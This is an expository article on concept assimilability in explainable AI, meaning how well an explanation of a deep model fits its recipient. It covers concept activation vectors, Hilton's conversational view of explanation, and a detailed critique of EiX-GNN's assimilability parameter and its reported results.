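# Concept assimilability: measuring whether an explanation of a deep model fits the person who receives it

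## Explanations of deep models and the people who receive them

Concept assimilability is how well a particular person can take in and use the concepts in an explanation of a machine-learning model. The term comes from explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to explain how such models arrive at their outputs. Raison, Bourdon and Helbert (2022) introduced it in *EiX-GNN*, a method for explaining neural networks that work on graphs. The term relates to an older problem, which is that an entirely accurate explanation can still teach its reader nothing.

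### What there is to explain

A deep model is a neural network with many layers. It receives a photograph as a list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per class ("zebra", "fire engine"), and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled examples until most of the model's predictions are correct.

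*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), puts the size of such networks at hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and the largest models of 2026 are far bigger. The term "black box" is a little misleading, because anyone with access to the network can print out every weight and activation. The difficulty is that the printout doesn't show what these numbers mean. If unit 212 of the ninth layer has the value 3.7, that value contributed to the final score, but no engineer assigned the unit to stripes or hooves, and it may respond to something that no language has a word for.

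Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, treat explaining a model as translating between two spaces. The model's state is a point in a space *E*ₘ, whose axes are input features and activations. People think in another space, *E*ₕ, whose axes are concepts such as "curly" or "striped". An interpretation is a function *g* from *E*ₘ to *E*ₕ. This function need not be perfect. It may leave parts of the model's state unexplained, and it cannot cover every concept that people have.

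Earlier methods for images gave explanations in terms of individual pixels. A saliency map, for example, marks each pixel according to how strongly a small change in it would change the class score. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) argue in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that this is often the wrong level of abstraction, because people reason with groups of similar things, while a saliency map only picks out regions of one image.

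Some evidence suggests that readers learn little from such maps. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, some of which were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to determine whether each network's accuracy depended on the object or the caption. Fifty people recruited online studied saliency maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the model. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Yeh and colleagues say that people almost always answered correctly when they had concept scores instead. However, the experiment in the 2017 paper collected ratings only for saliency maps, so the comparison deserves some caution.

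### Concept activation vectors

Concept-based explanations use concepts instead of pixels. A concept is a unit from which someone builds an explanation, such as "striped", a group of nodes in a graph, or a clinical sign. The most influential method uses concept activation vectors (CAVs), which Kim and colleagues introduced. Suppose a network recognises zebras and someone wants to know whether stripes influence its predictions. The network has no "striped" class, and nobody labelled the training images for stripes.

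The analyst collects a set of photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations at one chosen layer. If that layer has *m* units, each photograph's activations give a point in *m*-dimensional space. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped points from the random points with a flat boundary. The CAV, written *v*, is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

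Having a direction for "striped" is not yet knowing that the zebra score depends on it. So the analyst takes photographs of zebras and calculates, for each one, how the zebra score would change if the activations moved a very small step along *v*. This is a directional derivative:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) stands for the activations that photograph *x* produces, *h* for the part of the network that turns those activations into the zebra score, and ∇*h* for the gradient of *h*. In an invented layer with two units, where *v* is (0.8, 0.6), a photograph with gradient (2, −1) has *S* = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so a step towards "striped" raises its zebra score. A photograph with gradient (−1, 0.5) has *S* = −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, so the same step lowers its score. The final figure is the TCAV score ("testing with CAVs"), the share of zebra photographs with a positive *S*. A score of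 0.9 means that a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score of nine zebra photographs in ten, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

The accuracy of the linear classifier indicates whether the network encodes the concept at that layer, and the sensitivities *S* indicate whether the prediction uses it. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two questions.

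A CAV can be meaningless, because any set of pictures, even a random one, will yield some boundary. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one well-known image network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one layer but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept.

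Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that an analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, for the same network and the same concept, because the random pictures differ. They proved that the vector's variance shrinks roughly as 1/*N* as the number *N* of random pictures grows, but that the TCAV score need not stabilize with it. Schnoor and colleagues attribute the problem to counting each photograph as a yes or a no. Where a concept has little influence, *S* is close to zero, and a tiny change in *v* switches the photograph from one to the other. They propose counting such a photograph as roughly half a yes.

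### The third place

A result such as "striped: 0.9" still has to reach someone. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who wrote in 1990 that "to explain" is a three-place predicate: someone explains something to someone. Miller calls whoever gives the explanation the explainer and the person who receives it the explainee. The explainer may be a program. An investigator can find the cause of an event without an explainee, but in Hilton's view, explaining the event also means closing a gap in what a particular explainee knows. Two explainees can have different gaps.

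*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as its worked example. Cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket, and one of them burned through. Both causes are true, but an explanation should mention the seals if the question is about the shuttle's design, or the cold if it is about the decision to launch that day. "Because it was cold" means little to someone who does not know that the rocket had rubber seals, and adds nothing for someone who already knows about the weather. An explanation that mentions "O-rings" may be true, but it is unclear to someone who does not know the word. Hilton calls fitting the answer to the hearer "tuning" and treats it as a separate stage from searching for the cause.

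Hilton also has experimental support for the separation. If a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks, people naturally blame the hammer. When Hilton's subjects learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test, they did not significantly revise their belief that the hammer broke the watch, but they judged the explanation less informative, less relevant and less good. These everyday events with simple causes are far from neural networks, but the result shows that an explanation can lose value to the hearer without people believing it much less. More recently, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) represents the hearer mathematically as a probability distribution over possible causal models of the situation. The speaker chooses a message by working out how such a listener will interpret it.

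Deep models raise the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, a sight-threatening disease, from 0 (absent) to 4. Their concepts were signs that doctors look for, such as microaneurysms and laser scars. For grade 1, the mild form, a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade had a relatively high score. This matched a known fault, since the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance at grade 1.

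Given the same result, an engineer who maintains the network but has never studied the eye can read that the concept "HMA" matters to class 1, but cannot tell that it should not. An explanation in terms of layers, gradients and suspect training labels might let the engineer start work immediately but be of no help to the doctor. Both explanations can describe the same model without error.

That pair of readers is hypothetical, but Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) studied 112 real developers and clinicians who were designing an explainable decision-support system together. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, they report that the two groups had opposing aims, with developers wanting to interpret the model and clinicians wanting explanations that made clinical sense. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* summarizes a further difference: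 developers treated the data as their source of truth and hoped to find new patterns, while clinicians relied on the individual patient and established medical knowledge. This evidence concerns what two professions want, which is less specific than what one person can follow. Readers also differ within a profession. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, a senior nurse thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did, though few interviewees raised the point.

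XAI researchers have acknowledged the recipient of an explanation, at least in definitions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an explainable system as one that gives details or reasons to make its functioning clear to a given audience. Yet Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, find that the field is less concerned with who explains, to whom and why than with explanation detached from any context. Miller also argues that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what will be useful to a lay user.

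The two-space picture has the same problem, since it uses a single *E*ₕ for everybody. CAVs do somewhat better in practice, because users can define a concept with their own examples, and someone who can pick out striped things presumably has the concept "striped". But when one person chooses the concepts and another reads the scores, the reader may not have those concepts, as when the engineer is given the doctor's list of signs.

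### Faithfulness, and what it leaves out

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A faithful explanation can describe a bad model. *Evaluating Explainability* describes a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of a medical image. An explanation that highlights the background is faithful, even though it has nothing to do with tumours.

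Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers check faithfulness through proxies. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) collects several, such as how closely the explanation reproduces the model's outputs, whether it misses anything important, and whether it includes anything unimportant.

An explanation built from CAVs can fail because it leaves out a concept. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model whose output depends on whether an odd number of coins landed heads. Each coin matters, but a person who knows all the coins except one can do no better than guess. A list of relevant concepts that omits even one may therefore explain none of the model's output, and TCAV scores don't measure whether the list is complete.

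They can also indicate that a model uses concepts it never learned. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without any microscope artefact, then audited it on images where the artefact often appeared together with melanoma. CAV-based scores for the artefact stayed high. The paper's proposed method, which accounts for correlations between concepts, put the artefact's importance below 1% in the last two layers.

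*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the proxies for it rest on different assumptions and their results can vary by task and model. Each proxy compares an explanation only with the model, so its score would be the same if the engineer replaced the doctor as the explainee. This leaves open how to measure whether an explanation that is faithful by a given proxy also suits its reader.

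## The first formal definition: the assimilability parameter of EiX-GNN

Raison and colleagues' method, EiX-GNN, accounts for the explainee before it produces an explanation. It represents the explainee by a number *p* between 0 and 1, which determines the size of the pieces that make up the explanation. They call *p* the "explainee concept assimibility constraint". In a 2023 thesis written in French, Raison replaced the odd spelling with *assimilabilité*, the equivalent of "assimilability".

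The reasoning behind *p* starts from a conversation, as Hilton's does, but adds that people learn concepts from coarse to fine. A newcomer to a subject has to learn the coarse concepts first, while someone with a solid background already knows them and needs only the details. Raison and colleagues wanted a parameter that would make an explanation coarser or finer to suit the recipient's background, and they developed it for networks that classify graphs.

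### Networks that work on graphs

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. For example, a Reddit thread can be represented as a graph whose nodes are users, with an edge between two users if one has replied to the other. A protein can be represented as a graph whose nodes are amino acids, with edges between those that lie close together. Each node also has a list of numbers, called its features.

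A graph neural network (GNN) updates these numbers layer by layer. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break each layer into three steps. The network first computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes from their current numbers and the relation between them. It then combines the messages each node receives from its neighbours, for example by averaging them. Finally, it mixes the combined message with the node's own numbers and passes the result through a non-linear function. After one layer, a user's numbers reflect the people that user exchanged replies with. After two layers, they also reflect the people those people exchanged replies with. To classify a whole thread, the network averages the final numbers of all the nodes and converts the average into a probability for each class.

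Explaining such a prediction usually means marking the part of the graph responsible for it. The GNNExplainer method of Ying and colleagues searches for a small subgraph that preserves as much information as possible about the prediction. The analyst can set a maximum number of nodes to keep the explanation compact. EiX-GNN also has a size setting, but Raison and colleagues interpret it as a property of the person who will receive the explanation.

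### From fragments to a relevance map

Take an invented thread with 40 users, one of whom, A, has exchanged replies with most of the others. A trained GNN has assigned the thread to a class, and someone wants to know why. In EiX-GNN a concept is a fragment of this graph, and *p* fixes its size:

|*C*| = ⌊*p* × |*G*|⌋

Here |*G*| is the number of nodes in the graph, |*C*| is the number of nodes in each concept, and the brackets mean rounding down. For the 40-user thread, the concept size and the computation required for a later step are as follows.

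| *p* | Users in a concept | Subsets in an exact Shapley calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 256 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 0.7 | 28 | 268,435,456 |

There are 780 possible pairs of users and about 5.6 billion possible groups of 28, so the method works with a random sample of *L* concepts. In most of the experiments *L* is 70. The sampling favours nodes that seem to matter to the model. For two neighbouring nodes, a quantity *s*(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) measures how much the model's performance changes when the method removes one of them from the neighbourhood (an "ablation"). The weight of node *v*ᵢ is the average of *s* over its neighbours:

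*α*(*v*ᵢ) = 𝔼[*s*(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)], with *v*ⱼ drawn evenly from the neighbours of *v*ᵢ

Each node's probability of being drawn is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If node A has a high weight, it will turn up in many of the 70 concepts.

The next step compares the concepts in pairs, and it uses two quantities. Edge density *d* is the share of possible edges that a fragment actually has. For an undirected fragment with *n* nodes and *m* edges it is

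*d* = 2*m* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Four users with four edges between them have a density of 4/6. Raison and colleagues chose density because a GNN averages over neighbours, and an average over more neighbours should represent a locality more reliably.

The other quantity compares the model's responses. The method feeds each fragment to the GNN separately and obtains class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*c*) ln(*P*(*c*)/*Q*(*c*)), summed over the classes *c*, is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. It depends on the order of the two. If one fragment yields probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another yields 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. The 2022 text uses a single direction. Raison, in *Analyse et interprétation intelligentes des sémantiques de descripteurs en imagerie médicale*,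 his thesis, takes the average of both, which is 0.44 here:

*s*(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ) = ½ [*D*(*f*(*C*ᵢ)‖*f*(*C*ⱼ)) + *D*(*f*(*C*ⱼ)‖*f*(*C*ᵢ))]

The method then multiplies this by the ratio of the densities:

*a*ᵢⱼ = (*d*(*C*ᵢ) / *d*(*C*ⱼ)) × *s*(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ)

Both texts call *a*ᵢⱼ a similarity, although it is large when the model responds differently to the two fragments. Raison wants large values because two fragments to which the model responds similarly would give the explainee the same information twice.

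The method uses PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page devised for ranking web pages, to turn 70 × 70 comparisons into one ranking. PageRank can be pictured as a marker that moves between concepts at random, going from *C*ᵢ to *C*ⱼ with a probability proportional to *a*ᵢⱼ. A concept's rank, *r*ᵢ, is the share of time the marker spends there in the long run. In matrix form, **r** = **Â**ᵀ**r**, where **Â** is the matrix of the *a*ᵢⱼ with each row divided by its sum.

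In a small example, the densest concept ranks lowest. Suppose there are three concepts of four users each, the first with four edges and the others with two, and the divergence between any two concepts is the same. The densities are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. From the first concept, the marker is equally likely to hop to either of the others. From either of those, it hops to the first with probability 1/3 and to the remaining one with probability 2/3. The resulting ranks are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Raison and colleagues intended the opposite, since they write that the density term favours fragments that are close to fully connected. The ranking is reversed because dividing by row sums cancels the density of the concept the marker is leaving but keeps the density of its destination in the denominator.

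Ranking concepts does not yet distinguish between the users inside one. For that the method borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. A player's value is the average amount by which the winnings rise when that player joins, taken over all the teams that the player could join:

*γ*(*i*) = average over sizes *k* = 0, …, *K* − 1 of the average of *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) over all subsets *S* of size *k* without *i*

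The players are the *K* nodes of a concept, and the payoff *v* comes from the model's output. With *p* = 0.05, a concept might consist of A and another user, B. Suppose the model's probability for the predicted class is 0.5 with neither user, 0.7 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 0.8 with both. A adds 0.2 when B is absent and 0.3 when B is present, which averages 0.25. B adds 0 when A is absent and 0.1 when A is present, which averages 0.05. The method rescales the values within each concept so that their absolute values sum to 1, which gives A about 0.83 and B about 0.17.

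With 28 users in a concept, the same calculation would need about 268 million runs of the model, and there are 70 concepts. Raison and colleagues therefore use a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages over a manageable number of randomly chosen subsets.

The last step combines the two levels. The relevance of node *i* is

*R*(*i*) = Σⱼ *r*ⱼ *γ*ⱼ(*i*)

where *γ*ⱼ(*i*) is the rescaled Shapley value of node *i* in concept *C*ⱼ, or zero if the node is not in that concept. If A has a value of 0.6 in the first of the three concepts above and 0.8 in the second, and is absent from the third, A's relevance is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.45. The collection of all these numbers is the relevance map, which the explainee sees as a picture of the graph with some nodes highlighted.

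The explainee of the 40-user thread receives 40 numbers whether *p* is 0.05 or 0.7. The concepts are intermediate steps in a calculation, and the final map does not show the boundaries between them. Changing *p* can only change how the relevance is spread over the nodes. At *p* = 0.05, each of the 70 concepts contains two users, so each user appears in 3.5 concepts on average. At *p* = 0.7, each concept contains 28 users, so each user appears in 49 concepts on average, and any two concepts share at least 16 users. This overlap could make the second map look more blurred.

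### The Reddit threads

Raison and colleagues studied how *p* affects explanations of threads from REDDIT-BINARY, a collection of 2,000 discussions. They treated the users who reply most to others as the experts in a thread, and the explanation was meant to find them. Ying and colleagues had found star-shaped structures in Reddit threads, with one user in the middle and many around.

Raison and colleagues use *L* = 70 and *p* = 0.05 as their standard of comparison, which they call the omniscient setting. On one thread, they kept *L* fixed and varied *p*. At *p* = 0.7, users who had interacted only once still had a fairly important role in the map, although the experts scored higher. They consider this view global but imprecise, and suited to someone who needs little knowledge. At 0.3, the experts stood out much more and most of the one-time users had faded. The trend continued at 0.2, and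 at 0.1 the map was close to the omniscient one. They also tried *L* = 10, 30 and 50, and found that more concepts gave more precise maps.

The pictures show that *p* has a visible effect on the maps. But the experts in the pictures are participants in the thread, and the number of replies is a loose guide to how much someone knows. The pictures can't show whether an expert *reader* would be better served by the map at 0.1, or a beginner by the map at 0.7. A beginner might even do better with the sharper map, because "this user is at the centre of the discussion" is easy to understand.

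The choice of data makes this harder to find out. In an appendix, Raison and colleagues note that nobody needs prior knowledge to judge an explanation of a Reddit thread, whereas the protein data require some chemistry. This makes Reddit convenient for checking a map but poorly suited to demonstrating an adjustment for prior knowledge. The remaining appendices describe the datasets, classifiers, rival methods and scores, and contain no test with human readers.

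### Infidelity and sparsity

The numerical comparison uses five sets of graphs: the Reddit threads, 60,000 handwritten digits (MNISTSuperpixels), 1,113 enzymes and other proteins (PROTEINS), and two sets of photographs, MSRC-9 and MSRC-21, with 221 and 563 graphs. In the digit and photograph graphs, each node is a patch of the image. EiX-GNN, in its omniscient setting, is compared with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX. PGExplainer trains a small network to pick out important edges, while SubgraphX searches through connected subgraphs and scores them with Shapley values.

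One of the two scores is infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced as a measure of faithfulness. It treats the relevance map as a prediction of how the model's output will change if someone disturbs the input, a reading that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also gives:

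INFD = 𝔼[(**I** · *φ* − (*f*(**x**) − *f*(**x** − **I**)))²]

Here **x** is the input, **I** a random disturbance, *φ* the relevance map and *f* the model. Suppose a disturbance lowers A's feature by 1 and leaves the other features unchanged. If the map gives A a relevance of 0.45, the predicted fall in the output is 0.45. If the output falls by 0.40, the squared error is 0.0025. Infidelity is the average of such errors over many disturbances, and a lower value is better.

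The other score is for sparsity, meaning how far a map concentrates on few nodes. Raison and colleagues measure it by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *π*ᵢ ln *π*ᵢ

where the *π*ᵢ are the shares of relevance and sum to 1. If all of the relevance is on one node, *H* is 0. If it is spread evenly over 40 nodes, *H* is ln 40, or about 3.7. Their source for using entropy is *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008), by Niall Hurley and Scott Rickard, who actually found that the Gini index was the only common measure to meet all six of their criteria.

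EiX-GNN performed best in every comparison, by very large margins. The table shows its scores next to the best rival scores. The infidelity scores are for normally distributed disturbances.

| Dataset | Infidelity, EiX-GNN | Infidelity, best rival | Entropy, EiX-GNN | Entropy, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNISTSuperpixels | 5.69 | 1,310 | 0.94 | 170 |
| PROTEINS | 0.238 | 8.23 | 0.94 | 14.0 |
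| MSRC-9 | 0.0000229 | 1,140 | 0.90 | 44.5 |
| MSRC-21 | 2.02 | 874 | 0.85 | 279 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 0.0264 | 235 | 0.40 | 39.5 |

The entropies reported for the competing methods cannot be right. Entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of nodes, so even the lowest, 14.0 for SubgraphX on proteins, would require a protein with more than a million amino acids. No real graph is large enough to have an entropy of 170. The competing methods' relevance values probably did not sum to 1 when they went into the formula, while EiX-GNN's did.

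A difference in scale would also distort the infidelity scores. Multiplying every number in the example map by 100 would leave the order of the users unchanged, but it would raise the predicted fall to 45 and the squared error from 0.0025 to almost 2,000. EiX-GNN's values are small by construction, because the ranks sum to 1 and so do the absolute Shapley values within each concept. GNNExplainer's values come from a mask for selecting which edges and features to keep, and a mask value of 0.9 was not designed to mean that the output will fall by 0.9. On REDDIT-BINARY, GNNExplainer's infidelity was 5,170, which means that it typically missed the change in output by about 72 units, while EiX-GNN's infidelity on the same model was 0.16. Raison and colleagues do not describe any rescaling of the other methods' maps. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues had warned about a related mismatch between maps that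 give the change in output directly and maps that give only the sensitivity to each feature, and they advised comparing the two kinds separately.

The reporting also has smaller problems. The text claims that EiX-GNN's advantage in sparsity is at least a factor of 1,000 on the digits and Reddit, and at least 10,000 on MSRC-9. In the paper's own table, the advantage over the best rival is a factor of about 180 on the digits, 98 on Reddit and 49 on MSRC-9. These results therefore give little reason to believe that EiX-GNN is more faithful than its rivals, let alone by how much. Faithfulness scores for graphs have also drawn more general criticism, and *GInX-Eval* proposes replacing them with a procedure that fine-tunes the model and then measures how informative the removed edges were.

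For assimilability, the effect of *p* matters more than the comparison with rivals. When Raison and colleagues varied *p*, infidelity did not change on average, while small values gave sparser maps. They conclude that EiX-GNN provides a relevant explanation whatever the explainee knows. The finding supports half of this conclusion. If it holds up, one can adjust the map for a reader without making it less faithful, which is an advantage because simplifying an explanation could easily make it less accurate.

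However, infidelity is calculated from a map, a model and a disturbance, so it does not measure whether an explanation suits its reader. A flat curve is equally compatible with *p* = 0.7 being ideal for beginners or useless to them. The curve may also be flat partly because, when the values in a map are small, much of the score can come from the model's reaction to the disturbance, which *p* does not affect.

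### What *p* measures

It is unclear whether a high *p* means high or low assimilability. In the definition, *p* is proportional to the explainee's assimilability, so a high value should describe someone who takes in concepts easily. In the Reddit experiment, however, the explainee who can reach the finest understanding has a low *p*. Calling *p* a "constraint" could reconcile the two if a tight constraint meant a limited reader, but one paragraph of that discussion links a high constraint to general information for non-specialists and then links a rising constraint to progress towards expert understanding. Raison's thesis corrects one of these sentences but not the others. The formula and the pictures are consistent with each other, since in both a small *p* means small fragments and a sharp map, which Raison and colleagues intend for experts. On that reading, *p* measures coarseness and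 falls as assimilability rises.

Even with the sign settled, *p* sets concept size as a fraction of the graph, but a person's ability to handle detail presumably doesn't grow with the graph. The explainee with *p* = 0.1 gets concepts of four users in a thread of 40 and concepts of 400 users in a thread of 4,000. *GraphXAIN* (2024), a method that turns explanations of GNNs into written narratives, instead shows at most seven nodes and seven features, however large the graph. The limit comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work on how many items people can process at once. It is the same for every reader, but it does restrict something the reader sees.

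Both ends of the range also cause problems. At *p* = 1, every concept is the whole graph, so all the divergences are zero and there is nothing to rank. At *p* = 0.05, a graph with fewer than 40 nodes gives concepts of one node or none, for which the density formula has no value, so a parameter meant to describe the reader's background can fail because the graph is small. Even in the 40-user thread, a concept of two users who never exchanged a reply has a density of zero, and a program has to substitute another number because it can't divide by zero.

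A deeper question is whether fragment size can stand in for knowledge. Raison's thesis gives the most explicit argument that it can. Deep models gradually combine low-level information, such as fine variations in an image, into high-level information, such as the probability of a class. Anyone interested in the subject can understand the probability, but only a specialist in image processing can understand the fine variations, so small fragments should suit specialists.

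This works for the example, but it doesn't generalize easily. GNNExplainer found structures such as rings and NO₂ groups in molecules. A chemist recognizes a ring as one familiar thing, while a beginner sees several separate atoms, so here it is the expert who can use the larger unit. A random set of 28 amino acids is not a simple idea for anybody. The sampling weights make the fragment likely to matter to the model, but nothing makes it correspond to a concept that a person might have. An EiX-GNN concept comes from one graph and, unlike "striped", has no name and no further examples that someone can point to. *GCExplainer*, by Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, instead looks for concepts that help to explain a GNN's behaviour globally, with a human in the loop.

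Finally, the method provides no way to choose *p*, such as a questionnaire, a test of background knowledge or a record of which earlier explanations the person followed. Raison and colleagues chose the values in their experiments by hand. The example in the *Official implementation of EiX-GNN* (2023) loads a protein dataset, builds a classifier and calls the explainer without setting *p*, so anyone who copies it gets the default value, regardless of how much biochemistry they know.

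### Raison's own criticisms, and later work

Raison acknowledges much of this. In his thesis's section on limits, he writes that a single real number may seem slight for something so complex and hard to define, and he calls the method a first sketch ("une première ébauche"). He says that tying *p* to the size of concepts was a natural choice for this kind of network, but that others were possible, including calculations that build in some prior social knowledge. In the thesis's conclusion, he describes *p* more modestly, as a parameter for adjusting the granularity of an explanation.

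He also criticizes the calculation. It depends entirely on the sampled concepts, and removing nodes one at a time may be too crude a way to find good ones. The density ratio treats its numerator and denominator unequally for no reason related to explanation, and when it is multiplied by the divergence, one of the two can dominate. The ranking time grows with the cube of *L*. The evaluation had no ground truth, and he lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of the subjective assessments. That weakness applies directly to the Reddit pictures, because the people who interpreted them knew the value of *p* and what they expected to see. He does not mention the lack of a test with readers.

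No later work appears to have adopted *p* as a measure of the explainee, although interest in its two ingredients has continued separately. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (2026) presents a GNN that researchers can interpret through concepts at the level of nodes, subgraphs and whole graphs. Its authors believe it is the first to offer different levels of concepts, which suggests that they either did not know of EiX-GNN or did not count a variable fragment size as a level. These levels describe the model's reasoning rather than different readers. The *WSDM26 GNN XAI Tutorial*, prepared for a 2026 conference on web search and data mining, focuses on usable explanations for GNNs and considers what users need, but as part of designing whole systems.

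## What assimilability means and what it does not

Raison and colleagues use the single number *p* for several things. They want the explainer and the explainee to share concepts that both are aware of and can deal with, and they want the explanation to suit the explainee's "background or expectation". They also expect a beginner to take in coarse concepts before finer ones. Being aware of a concept, being able to deal with it, expecting it and being ready to learn it are different, and the same person can do well at one and badly at another.

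*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation of a model as a representation of the model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. A model is explainable if some representation of it is accurate, uses a language the audience can understand, and achieves the purpose. Each explanation combines a claim about what part of the model does with evidence for that claim, and the two can suit different people. In the paper's medical analogy, a patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by keeping the heart rate down, while a pharmacologist can check the trials behind the claim.

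Merry and colleagues don't define "understandable" separately, although an explanation's success can depend on it. They consider a linear regression with 10,000 features, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. It is easy to state exactly what each coefficient does, but for most audiences this explains nothing, because it doesn't show which features matter or why the model made a particular prediction. An explanation might succeed if it grouped the features into, say, demographics, laboratory values and medication, but 10,000 arbitrary features may have no such groups. The ungrouped explanation has the right form and fails only because people can't understand it, and Merry and colleagues let the audience judge that.

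A concept is assimilable to the extent that a particular explainee, the person receiving the explanation, can take it in and use it correctly for a particular purpose. The purpose determines how much the explainee must be able to do with the concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that someone who only wants to make crude interventions on a model may be satisfied with a different level of detail from someone who wants guarantees about its performance. The claim that "people understand concepts better than pixels" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which concepts, which people and what they are trying to do.

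### Four readings

Merry and colleagues' main worked example is PREDICT, a model that estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next five years. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use it. The model has 12 predictors, including age, smoking and atrial fibrillation, and three interaction terms. Merry and colleagues wrote their explanation of PREDICT for academics with experience of predictive models. If a doctor gave the same explanation to a patient, it could fail in several ways.

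The patient may not know one of the concepts used in the explanation. Someone who has never heard of atrial fibrillation can read that it affects the risk and still not know what it is.

A patient who knows every concept may still be unable to handle so many at once, or in so much detail. Each of the 12 predictors might be clear by itself, but the effect of diabetes depends on the patient's age, and keeping track of three such interactions is harder than knowing what "age" and "diabetes" mean.

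An explanation can also fail to connect its concepts to what the patient knows and expects. Suppose a model predicted a higher risk for people on blood-pressure tablets than for otherwise similar people. A doctor might expect this, because doctors prescribe the tablets to people who have had high blood pressure. A patient who expects the tablets to lower the risk might conclude that they are harmful and stop taking them.

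A patient who lacks a concept may or may not be able to learn it. Describing atrial fibrillation as "a kind of irregular heartbeat" may be enough, but the log-hazard scale, on which PREDICT adds up its contributions, would take longer to teach.

These four readings can rank the same people differently. A medical student may have fewer of the concepts than an experienced nurse but learn new ones faster. Whether someone has a concept, can handle it and can connect it are facts about that person now, but whether they could learn it depends on how much time and teaching they get. Anyone measuring this has to specify whether the explainee has a minute or a semester. A definition helps someone who lacks a concept, but for someone who already has too many concepts to handle, it is only more to read. Because the remedies differ, one number such as *p* isn't enough to determine which one a person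 needs.

### Assimilation and accommodation

The word "assimilate" has a technical meaning in the work of Jean Piaget, a psychologist who studied how children's thinking develops. Brock University's *Foundations of Education* defines assimilation as interpreting new information in terms of concepts one already has. A preschool child who has the concept "bird" may at first use the word for anything that flies, including butterflies and mosquitoes. Accommodation is changing one's concepts when they don't fit, as when the child narrows "bird" to exclude insects. *The Construction of Reality in the Child* (Piaget, 1955) calls assimilation "conservative" and accommodation "the source of changes".

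Raison and colleagues argue that the machine should adapt its explanations to the person, because reshaping what it presents is easier than forcing people to think in a very different way. This argument requires only assimilation. It covers the first three readings, in which the explainee's concepts stay as they are. Counting the ability to learn a concept as assimilability stretches the word, because some learning consists of accommodation.

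How much a person's existing concepts must change depends on what they are learning. In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), Posner, Strike and colleagues borrow two of Piaget's terms without committing themselves to his theories. Students assimilate when they use existing concepts to deal with something new, and accommodate when they have to replace or reorganize their central concepts. A patient who learns that atrial fibrillation is a kind of irregular heartbeat combines two ideas they already had, which is close to assimilation. Special relativity requires accommodation, because students have to give up the idea that time passes at the same rate everywhere. Posner and colleagues interviewed college students who had completed a unit on relativity, along with several physics instructors, and found that such changes were gradual and included many false starts. An explainer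 therefore cannot expect a change like this from a few lines of text next to a prediction.

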